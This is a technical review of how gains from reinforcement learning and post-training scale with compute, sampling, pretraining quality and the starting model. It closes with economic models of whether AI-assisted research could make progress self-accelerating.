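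The best way to divide the compute also depended on how success was measured. A judge of reasoning quality preferred runs with a moderate number of updates, while runs with the most updates tended to be more accurate on two mathematics tests. But the best accuracy under each of the five kinds of reward was between 69.8 and 71.4 percent on 500 questions, and chance alone would produce differences of that size. The policy also wrote only two answers per problem. Wilhelm and Kao propose no general rule for dividing compute, and recommend that researchers report how they divided it as well as the total.

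### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

Developers can also use more compute when the model is in use, known as inference compute, for example by letting it reason for longer before it answers. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the benefit of 100 times more inference compute.

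Ord's evidence comes from charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. OpenAI launched the first of these, o1, in 2024 with two graphs of its accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against training compute and the other against inference compute. The compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, but Ord inferred from the tick marks that each covered a factor of about 100, and a labelled version confirmed this. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while more training compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The training line was therefore about half as steep, so the same gain in accuracy would take about twice as many tenfold increases in training compute.

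A later chart showed accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent as OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold between the start of o1's training and the end of o3's. If the lines on both charts are straight, going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 4,300 times as much compute according to the earlier chart and 7,400 times according to the later one, so Ord's round figure is somewhat high. Ord also compared finished models and found that o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens for the same accuracy. GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar factor, but Ord assumes that its training also increased tenfold, so that comparison adds little independent support.

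Ord then extends the estimate to a jump as large as those between GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Earlier work, some of it on board games, suggests that about 1,000 times more inference compute would give a similar improvement. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, the same jump would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. This estimate is much less secure than the first because it takes a ratio from other systems and applies it far beyond the range of OpenAI's charts.

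Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute only because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning accounts for 1 percent of training compute, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by less than a tenth. Once it equals pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested for its Grok 4 model in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before scaling reinforcement learning began to require large increases in total compute.

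### Objections to the estimate

Percentage accuracy on AIME is an arbitrary unit, and a different unit would change the shape of both lines but not the comparison between them. If ten times more training and three times more inference lead to the same accuracy, they are also equal on any other scale that ranks models by that accuracy. The two-to-one ratio is therefore more robust than the claim that reinforcement learning scales badly in absolute terms.

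The ratio assumes that training compute and inference compute can replace each other. Ord notes that accuracy sometimes plateaus well below 80 percent as inference compute increases. If more training raises that plateau, no amount of extra reasoning would let the less-trained model match the accuracy of the more-trained one. Ord partly supports this possibility when he argues that the main benefit of reinforcement learning was to let models make use of chains of thought about 30 times longer.

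Training is also a one-off cost, while longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Suppose a developer has spent T on training, half of it on reinforcement learning, and will spend D on running the model over its lifetime. Ten times more reinforcement learning would cost another 4.5T. Tripling the length of the reasoning would cost another 2D, so training is cheaper if D is more than 2.25 times T, which is plausible for a widely used model. The next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would cost another 45T, which would be worthwhile for very few models.

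Ord links the shallow slope to how little information the model gets from reinforcement learning. A long answer earns a single score, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every token. He estimates that pretraining provides more than 10,000 times as much information per unit of compute. But if that ratio stayed constant, it would only shift the curve to the right on a logarithmic compute axis, without changing its slope. The ratio has to grow during training to flatten the curve, which happens if answers get longer, since each still earns only one score.

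Better algorithms and hardware can offset some of the cost. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, accepts that returns look logarithmic but estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 3 each year and hardware progress by 1.4. Together, these would increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years with no growth in spending, so the millionfold increase in Ord's calculation would take just under ten years. The post also notes that pretraining progress seemed to be slowing in 2023, shortly before reasoning models appeared, and that long trends often consist of overlapping S-curves.

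The S-curve measurements fit that picture. If accuracy starts near 0 and its ceiling is 100 percent, going from 20 to 80 percent multiplies s/(1 − s) by 16. If that takes 10,000 times the compute, B is about 0.3, and returns are sublinear from the start. In Khatri and colleagues' standard runs, B was 1.92, and the policy went from 20 to 80 percent of its possible gain with only 4.2 times the compute. The difference may arise because a single run on similar problems improves quickly but levels off at a low ceiling, which developers then raise with longer answers, larger batches and new problems, each of which takes more compute. The long-run trend would then be much flatter than any one run. OpenAI may also have trained on problems of very mixed difficulty, which the model learned to solve at different times.

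### Releases in 2026

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for any token. Its reinforcement learning began from a base model that had never trained on examples of reasoning, and performance rose log-linearly over thousands of steps. Two changes to GRPO helped keep the training stable. One adjusted how far an update could raise the probability of unlikely tokens, so the answers stayed varied, and the other capped extreme updates. The finished model scored 97.0 percent on the 2025 AIME and 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

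The log-linear gains are measured against training steps, and later steps used more compute. Microsoft AI first limited answers to 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly doubled the limit until it reached 128,000. If the average length of an answer grew in proportion to the number of steps, total compute would grow as the square of the steps. The gains would still be log-linear in compute, but a tenfold increase in compute would bring only half the gain of a tenfold increase in steps.

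These results make it look less likely that the gains from reinforcement learning will end early, but they don't contradict Ord's slope. He described log-linear growth, and Microsoft was starting from a low base because it was training its first in-house reasoning model. AIME is no longer a useful test of whether the gains continue, because a model that scores 97 percent has almost no room to improve. A better test would be for a developer that already uses most of its training compute on reinforcement learning to increase that amount another hundredfold and report scores on harder tasks.

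Meta has since increased its training compute, but it made other changes at the same time, so the effect of the extra compute can't be isolated. The announcement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, attributes the August update to much more training compute on programming tasks and a wider variety of training environments. Meta also trained the model together with its new coding agent. If the experiments with 500 and 6,000 problems are a guide, the added variety may have allowed the extra compute to improve the model.

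## How the gains depend on the starting model

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model already writes sometimes, so how far a training run can improve a model may depend on the model it starts from. If post-training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the gains from repeating it must eventually run out, and further progress requires a better starting model. The gains could continue for longer if post-training can also create abilities. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by giving models many attempts at each problem.

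### One attempt or a hundred

If each answer has a chance p of being correct, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to an invented test of 100 problems, before and after training.

| Problems | Chance per answer, before | Chance per answer, after | Expected solved in 100 tries, before | Expected solved in 100 tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
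| 60 | 30% | 70% | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 20 | 5% | 20% | 19.9 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Pass@1 more than doubles, from 19.5 to 46.0 percent, while pass@100 falls from 89.8 to 81.0. The ten problems in the third row account for the whole fall. Losing them lowers pass@1 by half a point and pass@100 by nine points, so a developer who looks only at average accuracy would hardly notice the loss.

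Researchers often treat pass@k at a large k as a rough measure of which problems a model can solve at all. On that interpretation, the training in this example made the model more reliable but slightly narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared starting models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. The mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva mathematics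 benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version.

They also followed a single run, in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives percentages for those problems and for 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
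|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced 82 percent of the improvement in pass@1 on new problems. The next 300 steps added 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones, and pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4 points. Much of the later improvement was therefore specific to the training problems.

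A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model reasoned correctly. Answers on AIME, the school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues so read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The researchers could check only a handful of AIME problems this way. The starting models also caught up in programming, where the results are more convincing because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

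The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained version solved.

If the base model's pass@256 is an upper limit on cumulative gains from this kind of training, the run was still far from reaching it. Training had raised pass@1 on new problems from 10.2 to 28.3 percent, less than a third of the way to the base model's pass@256 of 69.1 percent. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms all stayed more than 40 points below that limit. Diminishing returns had set in long before the supposed limit could have caused them. The limit is also somewhat arbitrary, since a base model usually solves more problems with more attempts.

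### Longer training and more answers

The run in the table lasted 450 steps, with eight answers per problem. Nvidia's 2025 ProRL project trained for much longer and reported that this expanded the range of problems a model could solve. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the ProRL recipe, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained for 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles, with 16 answers per problem. The recipe periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty and allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. Both changes make it easier for the policy to move away from its starting point.

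Even so, the model plateaued at about 3,000 steps, and its mathematics scores fell when training continued unchanged. The scores began to rise again after Liu and colleagues raised the number of answers per problem from 16 to 512, so the plateau depended at least partly on the training method.

Their explanation concerns correct answers that the model rarely writes. Suppose a correct approach has a probability of 0.1 percent. A sample of eight answers includes it less than 1 percent of the time, and a sample of 512 includes it 40 percent of the time. When the sample misses it, training raises the probability of other successful answers, and the rare approach can lose probability even though it is correct. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens among 128,000, small samples made some correct tokens less probable, while very large samples made all of them more probable.

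This may explain why the base models in the earlier study had broader coverage, although the simulation covers single tokens rather than long chains of reasoning. Yue and colleagues had found that sampling 32 answers per problem during training, instead of eight, gave slightly better results at large k, but the base model still did better. They were able to run only 220 steps with 32 answers.

If a developer can raise the ceiling by sampling more answers per problem, the cumulative gains can be larger, but they take more compute. Each step with 512 answers per problem needs 32 times as many answers as before, and the samples must keep growing to find rarer solutions. At equal training time, the wider sampling still made better use of the hardware, so some of the extra compute could be offset.

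### Coverage can grow or shrink

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In their October 2026 study comparing two formulas for reinforcement-learning curves, Cheng and colleagues also drew 1,024 answers per problem from their Qwen3 model before and after training it on mathematics. They repeated the training and tests with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which Google had already trained to follow instructions.

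| Model and test | Pass@1, before | Pass@1, after | Pass@1,024, before | Pass@1,024, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3, GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3, BoxNet (puzzles) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 3, AIME 2025 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 3, BoxNet (puzzles) | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

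Each AIME has only 30 problems, and the change in pass@1,024 on each test comes from two of them. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so a model that guessed at random would almost certainly find every answer in 1,024 attempts per question. The fall to 97.5 percent means that the trained model had become too consistent to find some answers by chance, which is not a real loss of scientific ability.

BoxNet gives the clearest evidence of broader coverage. After training only on math problems, both models solved far more of its puzzles within 1,024 attempts. Adding programming problems to Qwen3's training raised its share of puzzles solved further, to 67 percent. But on programming contests, Qwen3's coverage then fell by about 2.7 points, whereas it had risen very slightly with math training alone.

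Broader coverage still doesn't prove that a model has learned anything fundamentally new. A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of being solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 1 in 200, that chance rises to 99.4 percent. The model then seems to have gained a new ability, although it could already solve the problem occasionally before training.

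Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this in a model where each answer starts with a choice of strategy. Coverage at k attempts depends mainly on problems with a success rate of around 1/k. Coverage rises when training makes rare but valid strategies more common, and falls when training suppresses them. Both can happen while the set of strategies stays the same.

They also compared the strategies in 16 answers from each Qwen3 model to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model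 never uses a strategy. If it used one in 5 percent of its answers, a sample of 16 would miss it 44 percent of the time.

For cumulative gains, the distinction between a new ability and a very rare one may matter less than it seems. A developer who samples 16 answers per problem will almost never see a solution that appears once in 10,000 answers. If early training raises that rate to one in 200, ordinary training can then find the solution and build on it. But early training can also suppress rare solutions, and later training can't build on those.

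### Help from a stronger model

A developer can also train the starting model on reasoning that it almost never produces itself. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had finetuned on solutions from its much stronger R1 model. It did better than its base model at every number of attempts they tested, which they took as evidence that learning from a teacher can add new ways of reasoning.

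*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two methods. It uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for base models from Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek.

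Very weak models seem to need this help most. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on probability and combinatorics problems. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy on 200 new problems from 2.6 to 3.5 percent. Accuracy reached 5.6 percent when the model first learned from one worked solution per problem and then went through ordinary reinforcement learning. It reached 14.2 percent when the model first learned from several solutions per problem, some of them written by a 32-billion-parameter model, and then sampled more answers per problem during reinforcement learning. This full method brought almost no improvement on a collection of general reasoning puzzles.

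In all these cases, the ceiling rose because the model received information from outside. A weak model can catch up with a strong one this way, but this can't explain how the strongest available model would keep improving, since it has no better teacher.

### What RLHF did for small and large models

Ability and helpfulness were already hard to separate in early work on RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations and comparisons, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. On prompts from users of OpenAI's API, people preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

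People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers, the figure fell to 71 percent. On the scale of the reward formula, InstructGPT's lead fell from 1.73 to 0.90. A few examples could therefore produce roughly half of the improvement without any training, which suggests that GPT-3 already had much of the necessary ability.

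Bai and colleagues found a similar limit in Anthropic's models the same year. After RLHF, their small models got worse at a wide range of standard language tests, a decline the researchers called an "alignment tax". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples, and scored about the same as before when examples were included. RLHF also improved the programming scores of models already finetuned on code, which the researchers thought was probably because the models followed instructions better.

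Larger models therefore gained more from RLHF in these tests, in the sense that they could learn to be helpful without losing other skills. Their scores with examples did not change after RLHF, so there is little sign that their underlying ability had grown. Neither result shows how quickly the benefit increases with model size, or whether a second round of RLHF would help as much as the first.

### Better pretraining, steeper gains

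Measuring how pretraining affects later gains requires varying only the pretraining, which is too expensive with large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, finetuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained some of them on puzzles by reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

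The main analysis covers 36 reinforcement-learning runs that start from models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each pretrained for different lengths of time. It fits the log-linear formula to each run to estimate the score at a chosen reference amount of reinforcement-learning compute and the slope, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute.

Pretraining loss closely predicted the score after reinforcement learning at the reference amount. Ranking the models by loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by score, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the highest reference amount in the main comparison and 0.93 at the lowest. Scores before reinforcement learning followed the loss less closely, so this training seems to have revealed differences between the models that their initial scores partly hid.

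The slope also increased with pretraining. Ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on which model size the team left out of the fit. Ten times as many parameters raised it by only 0.4 to 1.4 points. A better-pretrained model thus started higher and gained more from reinforcement learning, but because the formula uses the logarithms of both inputs, the gains still grow far more slowly than either input.

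For the smallest of the four sizes, some runs lasted long enough to estimate a ceiling. The ceiling ranged from 12 to 47 percent across ten models that differed only in how long they had pretrained, and it was again higher for models with lower loss. This is the most direct evidence that better pretraining raises the total that reinforcement learning can achieve.

Pass@16, by contrast, rose sharply at first for the 20-million-parameter model but stayed nearly flat for larger ones. More pretraining often improved it more than spending the same compute on reinforcement learning. The team looked at individual moves to find out why. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves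 that the model already preferred.

Shen and colleagues saw the same relationship between pretraining and later gains in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, using 14 versions pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. It is uncertain whether the relationship holds for much larger models. When they predicted the 680-million-parameter chess runs from the three smaller sizes, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, about three times the error for any other size. Chess also has exact rules and a vocabulary of just 81 tokens, while a language model's score may depend on knowledge that practice on puzzles can't supply.

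### Ending higher while gaining less

These results may be consistent with the earlier finding of Hou and colleagues that larger policies gained less from RLHF with a fixed reward model, because a model can gain less and still end higher. If a weak model improves from 30 to 45 percent accuracy and a strong one from 60 to 68, the strong model gains about half as many points, although both make about a fifth fewer errors.

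The chess study shows both patterns. On intermediate puzzles, better-pretrained models improved faster. On the easiest puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models soon had little left to learn, and their measured slopes were low. An S-curve is steepest in the middle, so the difficulty of the test partly determines whether the stronger model gains more from the same training.

The gains also depend on what judges the model's answers. A chess program or an answer key stays correct as the policy improves, but a fixed reward model does not, which probably explains in part why Hou and colleagues found shrinking gains. A model that judges its own answers might avoid this limit, since the relative generation-verification gap tends to grow with pretraining compute, but a stronger model would also have fewer mistakes left to find.

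Earlier post-training can also leave a model with less to gain. In the October 2026 runs, training on the same mathematics problems raised Qwen3's score on the 2024 AIME by 17.8 points and Gemma 3's by 3.4. Gemma had started 8.7 points higher, after Google's post-training, and finished 5.7 points lower. The two models differ in too many ways to establish the cause. Still, the size of a gain is a poor measure of how good the starting model is, since a model can gain a lot simply because nobody has trained it for the task yet.

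### A change of level or a change of slope

InstructGPT outperformed a model 135 times its size that had not had RLHF. This comparison shows that RLHF improved performance, but not how the improvement changes with model size, so it isn't evidence of enormous returns to scale.

Suppose a model's quality rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in size. The table shows two ways finetuning might improve it.

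| Parameters | Without finetuning | Finetuning raises the level | Finetuning also raises the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 billion | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| 100 billion | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 60 | 75 |

In both cases, the finetuned 1-billion-parameter model matches an unfinetuned model a hundred times larger, so testing only at that size can't distinguish the two cases. In the first case, finetuning is worth a hundredfold increase in size at every scale, and making the finetuned model ten times larger still adds 10 points. In the second, making it ten times larger adds 15 points, and at 100 billion parameters finetuning is worth a thousandfold increase in size.

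Even the second case only describes returns to model size. Measuring the returns to finetuning requires varying the amount of finetuning. If one unit of finetuning helps as much as a hundredfold increase in model size, a second unit might help as much as another hundredfold increase, only as much as a twofold increase, or not at all. In most of the experiments that added steps, comparisons or rounds, the second unit helped less than the first.

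The hundredfold figure also depends on how little size alone improves the result. If a tenfold increase in parameters adds only 2 points on some test, then a modest gain of 4 points from finetuning matches the effect of a hundredfold increase. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and making it larger was an inefficient way to teach it to follow instructions. A little finetuning can correct this kind of mismatch and improve the result as much as a vast amount of extra pretraining would, but later rounds have much less of the mismatch left to correct.

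## Whether improved models speed up the next improvement

A training curve shows how much a model gains when its developer adds compute, feedback or training rounds and otherwise keeps the method the same. It leaves out how the finished model may help build its successor, by earning money that pays for more chips, writing better training data, or helping researchers find a method with a better curve. The multiplication factor k, which is how much further improvement one unit of improvement makes possible, depends on these effects as well as on the curve.

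### From a training curve to k

In 2022, beren inferred that k was below 1 from the strongly sublinear returns to pretraining compute. But the inference also depends on how much a lower loss helps AI research, which the scaling curve doesn't measure. Suppose ten times the compute yields a model that doubles research output, and doubled output lets developers reach any given result with half the compute. A tenfold gain in effective compute then produces only a further twofold gain, and the gains shrink with each round. If the better model instead multiplied research output by 20, the gains could grow with each round, even with the same scaling curve.

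Logarithmic returns also leave open whether improved models speed up the next improvement. On a logarithmic curve, multiplying the compute adds a fixed number of points. But each point may raise a laboratory's or business's output by a fixed percentage, and that compounding can offset the diminishing returns. If ten times the compute adds 15 points and each point raises research output by 5 percent, output about doubles, which is far less than the tenfold increase in compute. At 20 percent per point, output grows about 15-fold, which is more than the increase in compute.

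Progress can also continue when improved models don't speed up the next improvement, as long as inputs grow exponentially for other reasons. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, mostly because investors paid for it. With logarithmic returns, that growth produces steady yearly gains.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capabilities and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. This is evidence that a new method can shift the whole curve, but since people developed this one, it is little evidence about whether models can develop such methods themselves.

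A steep stretch of a curve doesn't show that k is above 1 either. In the S-curves for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, doubling the compute early in a run can almost quadruple the gain, but the extra compute comes from outside and the run still levels off at its ceiling. If the finished model contributes nothing to the next one's training, k is zero. The small models that taught themselves to add ever longer numbers did have a loop, since each wrote the next one's training data. But skill at adding 100-digit numbers doesn't help anyone design a training run, so the loop could not spread beyond addition.

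### Elasticities around a loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when feedback can sustain itself. It tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capabilities.

Efficiency affects the search for further efficiency in two ways. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder to find. More efficient algorithms also produce more capable models, which speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues call this second path the core feedback loop. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and separate loops add up:

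total = direct elasticity + (elasticity of discovery to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency)

If the total is above 1, the growth rate of efficiency rises as efficiency improves, even when researcher numbers and compute stay fixed. The economists call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Suppose a 1 percent gain in efficiency directly raises the pace of discovery by 0.4 percent. It also raises capability by 0.8 percent, and each 1 percent gain in capability raises the pace by another 0.5 percent. The core loop, which runs through capability, then has a strength of 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5), and adding the direct effect brings the total to 0.8. Discovery speeds up, but by a smaller percentage than efficiency has grown, so the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls. If capability were twice as useful to research, the total would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate. Because the elasticities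 in the core loop multiply, one step near zero makes the whole loop weak, however strong the other steps are.

Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more compute and data. These additional loops can raise the total feedback above 1 even when the core loop alone would not.

The elasticities can also change as progress continues. Suppose AI improves only one of two necessary processes, and each uses half the compute. Making that process 10 times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8, and making it 100 times as efficient raises it by 1.98, but the factor can never reach 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the neglected process uses most of the compute. They think spurts are most likely where results are easy to verify. Models could therefore become much better at optimising algorithms without improving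 as fast at other valuable work.

### A threshold of 15 percent

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product that has to exceed 1:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency

This product corresponds to k when improvements are measured in percentages. The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of this return. Efficiency, staff and computing power have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

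They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Ten times the training compute has been associated with a rise of about 15 points, and they assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, those 15 points must make research about ten times as productive, or about 15 percent more productive per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to it had raised the company's research productivity by 15 percent.

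The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Early studies found no clear speed-up of engineering work from AI, while Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold one. A fourfold gain over 16 points puts the estimated actual gain at about 9 percent per point, compounded, which makes k about 0.56.

Even 9 percent may be too high, because the fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, and speeding up their work raises total research effort by less than that. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was of equal quality, he concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. An exact doubling over the same 16 points would be a gain of 4.4 percent per point.

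But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase in the rate. If the first doubling of productivity took 11 points and the second took 5, the later rate would be about 15 percent per point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the rate has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The result is also very sensitive to the return to research. The table uses other published estimates of efficiency growth that the economists list, while keeping research effort growing threefold a year and the estimated gain at 9 percent per point.

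| Yearly growth in efficiency | What it covers | Threshold per point | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 7% | 1.18 |

Of the two estimates that include post-training, one puts k above 1 and the other puts it below. The highest figure isn't a safe basis for predicting an explosion, because research effort may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If spending on such agents made up 10 percent of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year, the threshold in the threefold case would rise from 15 to about 20 percent.

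In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose." They consider the effect of capability on research to be the most uncertain step, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Fast progress without self-amplification

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences reached a similar threshold by asking whether a small improvement grows or fades over successive development cycles. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) defines a reproduction number:

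R = χa/σ

In R = aχ/σ, a is how much a unit of capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes after that unit is gained. If an improvement could speed up research by 6 percent, half of that gain survives, and the next improvement is 4 percent harder to find, then R is 0.75. If better testing let 80 percent survive, R would be 1.2, even though the model itself would be no more capable.

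More compute or staff makes both the feedback and the hardening happen sooner, so in the basic model it speeds up progress without changing R. A laboratory can therefore advance quickly with R below 1. It can also cross 1 without a visible jump, because amplification is slow just above the threshold. The length of a development cycle also limits progress. If R is 2 and an improvement takes half a year to affect research, extra progress can at most double every six months, however much research the laboratory does.

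Burtsev simulated a field where progress gets harder as capability approaches a fixed limit. The table shows how long capability takes to reach 50 percent and then 80 percent of that limit. He set the case without feedback to take 24 years, in line with expert surveys on human-level AI, and chose the feedback values for illustration. The highest R follows from his formulas.

| Feedback a | Highest R | Years to 50% | Further years to 80% |
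|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

When a is 3, R exceeds 1 only while capability is between about 11 and 30 percent of the limit, yet the time to reach 50 percent falls by almost half. Whether R exceeds 1 matters less in this model than the overall strength of the feedback. In every case, R falls below 1 as capability approaches the limit, unless a new idea moves the limit.

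In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

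Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these judgments.

The pace can double even if k is below 1. With k at 0.44, feedback would eventually multiply the progress from outside inputs by 1 / (1 − 0.44), or 1.8, about as much as METR attributes to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the feedback will keep strengthening, and one comparison of two periods isn't enough to show that it will.

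### Three ways to help a successor

A model can improve its successor's post-training by producing data, judging answers or inventing methods. The earlier experiments suggest different returns for each.

When models retrained on their own correct answers to a fixed set of problems, the gains soon shrank. A more capable model might avoid this by writing new problems and programs to check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could help design such training environments. They also suggest that the supply of post-training data may grow more easily than that of pretraining data, where better filtering seems to bring a one-time gain.

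Better judges also help, but when models judged their own answers, nearly all of the gains came within the first few rounds. A new generation of models may judge better, though training each generation takes much more compute.

Developers can reuse a new method in every later run, so one that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the compute budget each time. If models regularly found such methods, the sublinear gains from any single method would matter much less.

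### AI agents as post-training researchers

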